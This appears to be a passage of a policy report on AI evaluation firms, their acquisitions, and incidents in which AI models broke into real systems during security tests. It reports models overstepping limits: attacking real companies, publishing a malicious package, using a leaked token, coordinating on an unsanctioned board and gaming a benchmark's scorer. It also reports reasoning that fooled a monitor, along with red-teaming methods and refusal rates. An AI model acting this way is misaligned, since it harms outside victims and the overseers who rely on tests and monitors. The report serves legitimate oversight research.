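When one testing firm buys another, as Protect AI did with SydeLabs, the number of firms falls by one, but the combined firm may depend less on any single client. The effect on diversity depends on whether the combined firm keeps both sets of methods. In the earlier example, a conversational specialist and an agentic one together found 91 per cent of flaws. If they merged and both teams used only the conversational specialist's methods, they would find 59 per cent.

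A merger can help the public when developers choose what to publish. With two separate specialists, a developer that published only the cleaner report would reveal 9 per cent of the flaws. If the merged firm wrote one report covering both kinds of flaw, the developer would have to publish all of it or none. The merger helps only if the developer can't withhold the report.

### Promptfoo

Promptfoo is the clearest case of an AI developer buying a testing company that its rivals also used. Ian Webster led the team building language-model products at Discord, a chat service, and found that ordinary security scanners could not test them. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he wrote a testing tool at night and at weekends, then started Promptfoo with Michael D'Angelo in 2024.

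The tool automatically attacks a customer's product by sending it messages through the chat window or programming interface, using AI models that imitate ordinary or hostile users. When an attack succeeds, it records the attack, analyses why it worked and tries a refined version. It looks for general failures, such as leaking private data, and for failures specific to the product, such as a homework tutor offering political opinions or a sales assistant promising something the company can't deliver.

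Investors put about $23.4 million into Promptfoo, and Kovacs cites data that valued it at $86 million in July 2025. By March 2026 it had 23 staff. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, that 130,000 of them were active each month, and that teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it. Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

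Promptfoo mainly supplied testing tools to companies checking their own products, so its sale reduced public scrutiny of OpenAI less than the sale of METR or Apollo Research would have. But a gap in a tool that many companies use can affect far more tests than one evaluator could run.

OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source version. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, added that it would continue to support models from many providers. Neither OpenAI nor the founders promised that the people who maintain the tests would be independent of the people who sell Frontier.

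Promptfoo joined OpenAI on 16 March, according to a notice on its project page, although AI Central's *Staying the Course* (2026) puts the deal in early April. OpenAI appears to have kept the promises that outsiders can check. In April Promptfoo still used the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code, and still advertised side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Its programmers released a new version on 28 May and were still changing the code in June, according to ecosyste.ms data.

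On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its service for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead. By November, it had stopped customers from making changes in Evals and scheduled its shutdown for 30 November. Customers therefore had one fewer tool to choose from. Those who moved to Promptfoo gained some freedom, because it keeps tests in a file on the customer's own system, while Evals kept them on OpenAI's platform.

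A user named cboisen reported in *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's forum, that they could not find the button the guide had described for exporting tests to Promptfoo. The guide now explains how to recreate each test by hand and warns customers to check any AI grader they rebuild, since the scores may change.

OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo could matter most for the grader, because the grader determines whether an answer counts as a failure. TinyFish, a technology company, pointed out that Promptfoo's default red-teaming grader ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. If GPT-5 tended to miss a certain kind of harmful answer, every test using the default grader would undercount such answers, whichever company built the model being tested. This problem could have existed before the sale, and users can choose another grader, but OpenAI now owns both the model behind the default grader and the company that chooses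 the default.

TinyFish argued that users had valued Promptfoo for its neutrality, and that OpenAI's incentives could slowly erode it. The licence gives users some protection, since they could copy the code and continue the project without OpenAI. They would find it harder to replace the project's 248 contributors and the trust of large companies.

Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicted that companies using several developers' models might turn to more neutral suppliers, such as Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security. It gave no evidence that any customer had left. By then, two of the three had also been sold, though to security vendors rather than to a developer.

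There is little sign that OpenAI bought Promptfoo to silence a critic. AI Central counted seven OpenAI acquisitions in the first four months of 2026, including a medical records app and a start-up that made software for editing scientific papers. It grouped Promptfoo with OpenAI's purchases of tools for programmers. Even a purchase made for ordinary commercial reasons can leave staff at rival companies relying on OpenAI to test their products.

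### Why Scale AI's customers left

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that hired people to label and write training data for AI developers. Scale also evaluated models, and the American government's AI safety institute had chosen it as an outside evaluator four months earlier. Meta's stake carried no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta.

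Google, Scale's largest customer, had expected to pay it about $200 million that year but reportedly decided to cut ties within days of Meta's investment. OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale, but had begun before the deal. In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14 per cent of its staff. Its new chief executive blamed overly rapid expansion, so Meta's investment may not have been the only cause.

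Scale's customers had a good reason to leave whether or not Meta interfered. The data a developer orders can reveal what it is training its next model to do, and Google did not want Meta to find out. Promptfoo's users face less of this risk because, according to its project page, the tests run on their own computers. An evaluator with access to unreleased models is more like Scale. If OpenAI bought such an evaluator, Google and Anthropic would probably end its access, and the field would lose an outside check on all three developers.

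### The offer to Goodfire

In 2026, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a firm that studies models' internal workings. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while OpenAI was trying to understand that summer's security breaches. Citing the same report, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* says a senior OpenAI manager proposed paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire or making some other commercial arrangement. The proposed price was over four times the $1.25 billion valuation that Goodfire had announced in February.

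Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Thezvi treated this as a commercial motive and drew no explicit conclusion from it. In November Goodfire instead became one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, also made a small investment of $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

The possibility of being bought by a developer can affect an evaluator more than its fees do. Suppose publishing a harsh report would reduce the chance of a $5 billion sale by one percentage point. The owners' expected loss would be $50 million, and employees with shares would bear part of it. A rule that fees must not depend on results does not address this incentive. Turning down one offer does not remove it either, because the developer may make another.

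The incentive could also work the other way. An evaluator that finds an embarrassing flaw may impress a developer that wants to buy technical skill. An evaluator that hopes to sell to several developers would lose business if it seemed to favour one of them. Goodfire's refusal suggests that a reputation for neutrality can be worth a lot of money, at least while several developers compete for the same technology.

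METR is a non-profit with no shareholders who could profit from a sale, but a developer can still hire its staff. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Hiring one or two people may weaken an evaluator almost as much as buying it if they do the work the developer most wants.

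In October 2026 OpenAI was also in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a respected auditor of software, cryptography and AI systems, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. Wallstreet-online's *OpenAI schlägt zurück* reported that the talks were at an early stage and could have ended without a deal. Trail of Bits already worked with OpenAI to find flaws in open-source software, but it had also written security tools for Anthropic's Claude Code. A sale could make Anthropic and other clients less willing to show Trail of Bits their systems.

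Developers also buy security companies that don't test AI models. Cohere, a Canadian developer, signed a letter of intent in 2026 to buy Aisle, which uses AI to find flaws in ordinary software. All of Aisle's roughly 50 employees would join Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*. Such deals don't reduce the number of AI evaluators, but they may make it harder for evaluators to hire security experts.

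### The case for selling

Webster and D'Angelo argued that joining OpenAI was the fastest way to make AI products safer. The move gave their 23 people more resources and access to research on the models, while an outside firm mostly sees finished products. An internal team can test a model during training, when a flaw is easier to fix. Tests built into Frontier may also reach companies that would never have installed a separate tool.

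A security vendor with a few dozen staff may struggle to sell to large companies, many of which already buy from Cisco or Palo Alto Networks. If either supplier acquires it, more businesses may test their chatbots than would have hired the smaller firm.

The prospect of a sale also helps new evaluators to start, because venture investors usually get their money back when a company is sold or lists on a stock exchange. If a rule barred AI companies and security vendors from buying testing firms, investors would probably fund fewer testing firms. A narrower rule that barred only sales to developers whose models the firm tests would still allow purchases by most of the buyers in the table.

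These arguments are about finding and fixing flaws, which acquisition may well help with, but they don't show that the public will learn more. An employee of OpenAI can't give outsiders an independent opinion of OpenAI's models, however good the employee's access is.

### Nobody has compared findings before and after a sale

No published study appears to compare an AI evaluator's findings before and after an acquisition. Deal records show who owns each firm and sometimes what happened to its product, but not whether the firm became more lenient, more alarmist or better at evaluation.

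Promptfoo would be a good subject for such a study because its old versions are still public. A researcher could run the last version from before the sale and a recent version on the same models, and compare how many failures each reported. If the newer version reported fewer failures for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's or Google's, that would suggest a bias. The researcher would need to use the same grader for both versions and check whether any difference came from technically justified changes to the attacks.

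Old results will become harder to reproduce exactly as developers retire the models involved. OpenAI regularly retires models and plans to switch off the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, would make more durable test subjects and graders. Results from firms such as Lakera and CalypsoAI belong mostly to private customers, so outsiders could reproduce little of that work without those customers' help.

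### New evaluators and closures

Several organisations have started or expanded during these sales. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that had raised $7.5 million. AVERI mainly works on how outside audits should operate, so it adds more to the field's knowledge than to its testing capacity. Investors have backed private newcomers such as Vals AI. Recent fundraising will also let METR, an existing evaluator, grow.

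Consultancies are also entering the market, and the large accounting firms have begun to sell AI assurance services. Many of these firms, like Accenture, also help clients adopt AI. The Next Web reported that Accenture, Boston Consulting Group, Capgemini and McKinsey had joined an OpenAI programme to help companies use Frontier. Accenture therefore has business ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

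Accenture entered the field partly by buying Faculty, so the deal removed an independent firm and created a larger evaluator. Counting Accenture as a new entrant without subtracting Faculty would overstate the number of organisations by one.

Closures are harder to trace than acquisitions because buyers usually announce a purchase, while a small firm or university project that runs out of money may stop publishing without notice. No prominent safety evaluator is known to have closed for lack of funds in this period. Some less prominent ones may have closed unnoticed, especially academic groups that depend on short grants and free credits.

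The twelve firms in the table are now, or will become, part of ten larger groups. Palo Alto Networks owns both Protect AI and SydeLabs, and CrowdStrike is buying two firms. That will leave twelve fewer stand-alone companies, but if every buyer keeps its testing team, there will still be ten separately owned teams, nine of them outside OpenAI. Nobody keeps a register of new commercial testing firms, so the change in the total is unknown.

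The number of specialist evaluators of frontier models has probably not fallen. None of those that Brundage and colleagues named in January 2026 is in the table, and the AI Evaluator Forum has gained members, though some may have existed before they joined. So far, buyers have mostly acquired firms that test companies' AI products, while the organisations that publish assessments of the most capable models have remained separate.

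## Incidents and repeated assessments of the same systems

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems while taking security tests built by one evaluator, Irregular. This is the clearest known case of rival developers depending on the same outside firm. The companies and METR later reviewed the incidents, and some of the first explanations turned out to be wrong.

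### One faulty test environment

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. In each one, the testers gave a model a fictional scenario and told it to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Some models looked for their target on the real internet.

In one exercise, Irregular gave the fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database of live records. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real site whose name matched a fictional target. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a similar attack on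 a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular called it the "exact same" issue Anthropic had disclosed.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different scenarios. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In another, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. A name that happened to match a real company's can explain only the attack on that company, whereas the open internet connection affected at least three exercises. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, which also noted that Irregular gave no total number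 of incidents.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review 141,006 past evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic did not say how many of the runs used Irregular's exercises, so the rate in those exercises may have been higher. Irregular put the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the incidents before the review, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

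In a letter from his office, US congressman Greg Casar asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other cases. There was one more, in a set of transcripts missed by the AI agents Anthropic had used to choose which records to search. Anthropic staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The final count was four incidents in seven runs, and the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

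### Would more suppliers have reduced the harm?

Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of making an error like Irregular's. If three developers all use one supplier, there is a 10 per cent chance that an error affects all three. If each uses a different supplier, the chance that errors affect all three falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is affected rises to 27 per cent. On average, 0.3 developers are affected either way. More suppliers would therefore have spread the harm without reducing it, unless the others were more careful than Irregular or quicker to notice a mistake.

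A shared supplier can also pass on a warning. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular about the attacks, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about its case. If OpenAI had used a different firm, that firm would have had less reason to check. But customers can't count on a supplier to volunteer bad news. A commentary in SC Media proposes that contracts require an evaluator to notify every customer whose tests ran in a faulty environment, even if another customer's test revealed the fault. The evaluator would also have to record which configuration each run used, because otherwise it might not know whom to notify.

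The British AI Security Institute had a similar problem on its own systems in the same month. It had given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but had not told them what else they were allowed to do online. OpenAI wrote that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included using an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly visible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

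The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It also published more about its failure than Irregular did. The Record pointed out that the institute named the models, gave the number of incidents and promised an independent review. Irregular had a commercial reason to be discreet, because its customers were the developers whose models had misbehaved, and it delayed its account until they had all commented. These two cases suggest that a developer would gain more from a supplier with good monitoring than from simply having two suppliers, but they are too few to establish that government bodies monitor or report better than firms.

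Using two separate environments helped explain the incidents. Mythos 5 acted outside the limits of both, and there was no mistaken connection at the institute, so the problem was harder to attribute entirely to Irregular's configuration. However, neither evaluator had given the model clear rules about using the internet.

Other evaluators might have had undetected incidents. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone. This is only modestly reassuring, because Anthropic's initial scan missed a case.

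Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, check the block before each test, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor it in real time. These common rules need not make the tests themselves more alike, but they give Anthropic some say over test conditions, including internet access, which a realistic security test sometimes requires.

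### When the first explanation was wrong

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this account, Claude was wrong about its surroundings because its testers had misinformed it. According to Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company made a similar argument in a letter to Congress that it later walked back.

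Anthropic changed its mind after a longer investigation. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and altered the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence without the preceding context, they recognised a real system much more often. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also admitted that in July it had made overly strong claims about what Claude believed, based on what Claude wrote.

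One of Anthropic's new automated monitors made the same mistake when Anthropic tested it on the records. Because of Mythos 5's reasoning, it treated the environment as simulated and would have missed the attack. Human and automated reviewers can miss the same problem if both rely on the model's own account.

Anthropic's pre-release testing hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe either. None of its security exercises had combined a task that had no permitted solution with conflicting signs about whether the environment was real. Irregular's environment did so by accident and exposed the flaw.

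OpenAI first wrote, in July, that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to ExploitGym, the security benchmark they were taking. METR investigated on site and concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A developer that only locked away the answers would therefore leave the agents with a reason to attack the scorer.

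METR also reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's researchers had publicly described the board three weeks before METR published its report (Fortune, 2026). METR gave a fuller account and a different motive, but some of what seemed new in its report had come from OpenAI's continuing investigation.

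### METR's reviews of developers' conclusions

After an incident, a system has to be assessed again. METR has also reviewed developers' safety arguments when there had been no incident, under access terms that varied from case to case.

| What METR reviewed | Verdict | Evidence beyond the public report | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of whether hostile training could make gpt-oss-120b dangerous (2025) | 17 recommendations, six of them urgent | Early draft, details of the training data, transcripts from a trial on another model | OpenAI counted nine as adopted, METR eight |
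| Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low (October 2025) | Agreed | Unredacted report, internal review, interviews, written answers | Anthropic fixed many of the problems before publication |
| Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low (February 2026) | Agreed, but found the support inadequate | Survey details, METR's own tests | METR wrote a second review allowing for expected corrections |
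| Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low (August 2026) | Tentatively agreed, but criticised the methods | Examples withheld from the public | – |
| Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research (August 2026) | Found that progress had roughly doubled in speed | Internal models and other non-public information | – |

The review of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, had the most easily traced effects. OpenAI had trained a copy of the model to be harmful, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models, which then appeared less capable and therefore less dangerous.

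OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 working days. It also declined to publish its criteria for classifying a model as highly capable, though it told METR it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks. METR counted its request for the criteria as only partly met, which may be why the two totals of adopted recommendations differ by one. Other outside reviewers also advised OpenAI, so METR can't take sole credit for the changes.

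METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's pilot report that the risk of sabotage was low. METR's staff had first questioned Anthropic's employees, including about whether any whistleblowing had occurred. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 problems, six of them significant, and the final version listed 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems no longer listed and, at METR's suggestion, described some of the information it had removed from the public version.

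The main remaining disagreement concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning during complex tasks. METR thought the model could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

METR judged the February 2026 report more harshly. It faulted the staff survey, in which Anthropic had miscounted a missing answer, and objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

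Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR published its review of that section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or safeguards. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and some unpublished examples made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. METR had also agreed with Anthropic in 2025 partly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that gets weaker with each new model.

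METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November. In it, METR examined the possibility that it had accused Anthropic in the spring of overlooking. Thezvi quotes METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The result surprised METR's team, which had expected little acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

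Someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. METR learned this because it had access that other evaluators lacked, and a dozen more evaluators testing public models might not have learned it.

### Two testers, one model

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, after relaxing some of the usual safeguards, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 protected their hidden instructions well but were more vulnerable than o3 to some jailbreaks. In tests of factual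 accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

A rival company that evaluates a developer's model doesn't need the developer's fees, and it has skilled staff and tests that the model wasn't trained to pass. But it gains commercially if the model looks bad. When two companies evaluate each other's models, this may lead to harsh reports on both sides or to a tacit agreement to be gentle. Readers can't tell from the published results how much either company learned, since a developer may already have known of a weakness that it hadn't made public.

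METR and the AI Security Institute, neither of which builds competing models, both tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested it on software tasks in June 2026 and found that it often exploited flaws in the test environment. In the institute's security exercise the following month, the model not only used the stolen token but also registered accounts with outside companies and exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The attack failed, and OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. The exercise added to METR's finding by showing that the model's shortcuts could extend to other people's systems.

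Both evaluators found that the model pursued its goals by means the testers had not intended. They used different tasks and infrastructure, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a repeat of METR's tests would have been. But the institute's extra finding probably came more from the exercise it chose, with live internet access and an instruction to attack, than from any difference in how its staff think.

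### Difference or extra effort

Several of these discoveries required only another careful reader. Anyone who compared Anthropic's survey answers with its summary could have noticed the miscounted reply. Anthropic's own staff found the fourth security incident and overturned the company's explanation of the first three. They had more time by then, and METR's coming investigation gave them a reason to gather the records, so an outside evaluator can improve a developer's work before starting its own.

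Other findings depended on what an outside evaluator contributed. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion in May 2026 partly because it had measured the model's abilities with its own tests. Even in this case, it is hard to tell whether METR's staff think differently from Anthropic's or just had different data.

A fair comparison of internal and outside reviewers would give both teams the same documents and the same number of hours, have them work separately, and count what each found. The 2025 pilot came fairly close. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic published both METR's review and an internal review by two of its own researchers. But METR had received a draft of the internal review as part of its evidence, so any agreement between the two could come partly from METR having read it.

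Researchers also need to see what a document looked like before the review. METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with a list of differences between them (METR, 2026). For gpt-oss, OpenAI treated its early drafts as confidential and made METR remove a reference to how the final paper differed from an early draft. Readers can see which recommendations OpenAI adopted, but they can't independently check how much the review changed the paper.

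### Which second looks become public

These cases are a poor guide to how often a second review changes a result. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 such reviews and 20 lead to an important change. If half of those 20 become public, but only a tenth of the other 80, readers will see 18 reviews, 10 of which led to an important change. They might conclude that more than half of all reviews do so, when the true figure is one in five. If developers instead block most critical reviews, so that 5 of the 20 become public along with 40 of the 80, the apparent rate will be 11 per cent.

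Both kinds of selection probably occur. An incident that harms outsiders is hard to keep quiet and attracts investigators, while an uneventful review may not seem worth publishing. But OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the gpt-oss review, and METR has acknowledged leaving some unflattering claims out of other work to preserve its relationships with companies.

Developers also decide what to submit for review. Four of the five reviews in the table concern Anthropic, which has published long risk reports and invited METR to criticise them. A company that publishes no such reports for reviewers to fault can end up with a cleaner record than one that invites criticism. Ranking developers by the number of faults outsiders have found would therefore be a mistake.

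The table has the same limitation for evaluators, because METR wrote every review in it. METR's criticisms show that one well-funded evaluator with unusual access can find weaknesses in a developer's argument. To learn whether another evaluator would find different weaknesses, a developer would have to give a second organisation the same unredacted report and let it finish its review before it reads METR's.

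## Experiments on who tests and who judges

Experiments on AI testing have varied individual people, their instructions and the automated judges that score the results, but no published experiment appears to have varied the organisation.

### Matched attackers and matched judges

In January 2024 Google DeepMind ran an exercise called STAR, partly to find out whether it matters who the testers are. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,360 conversations in which 225 paid red-teamers tried to make a chatbot break its rules. A pool of 286 people, including most of the red-teamers, judged the results, though nobody saw the same conversation twice.

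Software generated each red-teamer's instructions by combining a rule to break, a level of aggression and a type of use to imitate, such as looking up facts. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group made half of the attacks on it, and outsiders made the rest.

Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both annotators' reasons and gave another rating. The annotators normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also had outsiders rate some conversations for comparison. The last column of the table gives the probability that a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur if group membership made no difference.

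| | Members of the group | Outsiders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Hate speech conversations that annotators judged to break the rule | 50% | 40–41% | Below 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations that annotators judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.33–0.37 |

Membership clearly mattered for people judging hate speech. It made no detectable difference to attackers. (For both rules combined, members judged 45 per cent of conversations to be violations. The paper's main text gives 30 per cent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39.)

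Annotators from the targeted group objected more often to indirect allusions and to "positive" stereotypes. Annotators from outside the group objected more often when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more inclined to excuse an answer that included a disclaimer.

There is no independent record of which remarks were hateful, so flagging more conversations does not show more accurate judgement. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group have more authority on this question because they know such speech from experience and suffer the harm. Their argument is about whose view should count, which no experiment could settle. Also, only 17 per cent of these conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so most of the comparison is between different conversations.

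The result for attackers doesn't rule out a benefit from varying them. Two groups can succeed equally often and still find different failures, and the detection models depend on how much those failures overlap, which the paper doesn't report. The detailed instructions may also have masked differences between the red-teamers, who chose little more than their topic and wording.

### Three efforts that looked for different harms

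Weidinger and colleagues also compared STAR with two older collections of attacks. Anthropic released one in 2022, from red-teaming its own models. The other came from a three-day public contest in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where visitors tried to break eight developers' models. The researchers added conversations from 2023 that ordinary users had flagged for bad chatbot behaviour. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to sort them into twenty topics, six of which appear in the table.

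| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Personal and financial data | 122 | 494 | 7 | 24 |
| Account passwords and security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Racism | 75 | 80 | 645 | 54 |
| Gender and race bias | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| All twenty topics | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 | 3,165 |

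Each effort concentrated on harms that the other two largely ignored. By the effective-number calculation, Anthropic's red-teamers covered the equivalent of about eight equally common topics, DEF CON's about ten and STAR's about seven. Weighted equally, the three efforts together covered about fifteen.

This may not be due to the different people involved, because the exercises also differed in other ways. STAR's instructions directed red-teamers towards race and gender. The exercises tested different models over about two years, during which developers changed what their chatbots would refuse. The software sorted whole conversations, so a chatbot's replies also affected which topic a conversation was assigned. DEF CON's largest topic, with 682 conversations, included many refusals.

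The last column casts some doubt on whether three different efforts are enough. Advice and recommendations made up 30 per cent of what users flagged, but at most 1.3 per cent of any red-teaming effort. Software and image analysis made up another 13 per cent of what users flagged and almost none of the attacks. STAR's red-teamers couldn't upload files, which may explain part of the gap, and some users were probably annoyed by poor advice rather than harmed by it. But all three efforts asked people to attack a chatbot, and people doing that don't ask it the things that ordinary users do.

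### The effect of instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, isolated one difference between such efforts, the instructions given to red-teamers. They took instructions that five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the British AI Security Institute, had written for human red-teamers. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same AI attacker followed every version, making a total of 22,500 attacks on five models, and the same AI judge scored the answers.

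The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful output. It was 21.7 per cent for instructions that included worked examples and 14.4 per cent for those that didn't. Instructions that defined harm had a lower rate than those that didn't, 15.1 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent, perhaps because the definitions prompted refusals. Naming a precise danger could also lower the rate. One well-guarded model, GLM-5.2, gave harmful answers to 13.9 per cent of attacks when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but to 5.3 per cent when they specified making the poison ricin.

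The researchers controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail, but not the examples and definitions, which came with the original documents. With only five documents, an effect that seems to come from the examples could come from something else in the same text. People may also follow instructions less literally than an AI attacker does. The patterns did recur when a stronger commercial model carried out the attacks.

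Differences in instructions are a confounder in a study of red-teamers' identity, but they are part of what a study of organisations examines, because organisations write the briefs. Two evaluators with interchangeable staff could find different flaws simply because their managers wrote different briefs. A single evaluator could cheaply get some of the benefit of using two by giving its teams several briefs, ideally written by outsiders.

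### Eight judges and the same answers

Testers' results also depend on who decides what counts as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight automated judges from earlier red-teaming papers to assess the same answers. One judge only searched for refusal phrases, three were trained classifiers, and four were versions of GPT-4o with different prompts. One of the researchers also labelled the answers by hand.

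The answers came from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, after an automated attack with 520 harmful requests. The attack success rates that the judges reported ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, and both extremes were for the same 520 answers from Llama-3. The rate based on the researcher's labels was 5.0 per cent, or 26 answers.

The lowest rate came from the HarmBench classifier, which flagged ten answers. All ten matched the researcher's labels, but it missed sixteen others, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The highest rate came from OpenAI's Moderation tool, which flagged forty answers, but only six matched. Nearly all the rest were refusals, most of them to help make bombs or other weapons.

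These two judges ranked the models in opposite order. HarmBench made Llama-2 look weaker (4.4 per cent compared with 1.9) and OpenAI's tool made Llama-3 look weaker (7.7 per cent compared with 3.5), though only the second gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other six judges put the models within one point of each other. All eight scored a second attack, which disabled the models' tendency to refuse, as far more effective than the first. Almost any of these judges is therefore reliable enough to detect a very large difference, but a small difference is doubtful whichever judge is used.

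Using more judges would not necessarily have made the results more accurate. The average of 1.9 and 7.7 per cent is 4.8, close to the researcher's 5.0, but only because one judge's misses cancelled out the other's false alarms. A developer that fixed everything either judge flagged would still have missed at least ten of the 26 harmful answers and spent time on 34 harmless ones.

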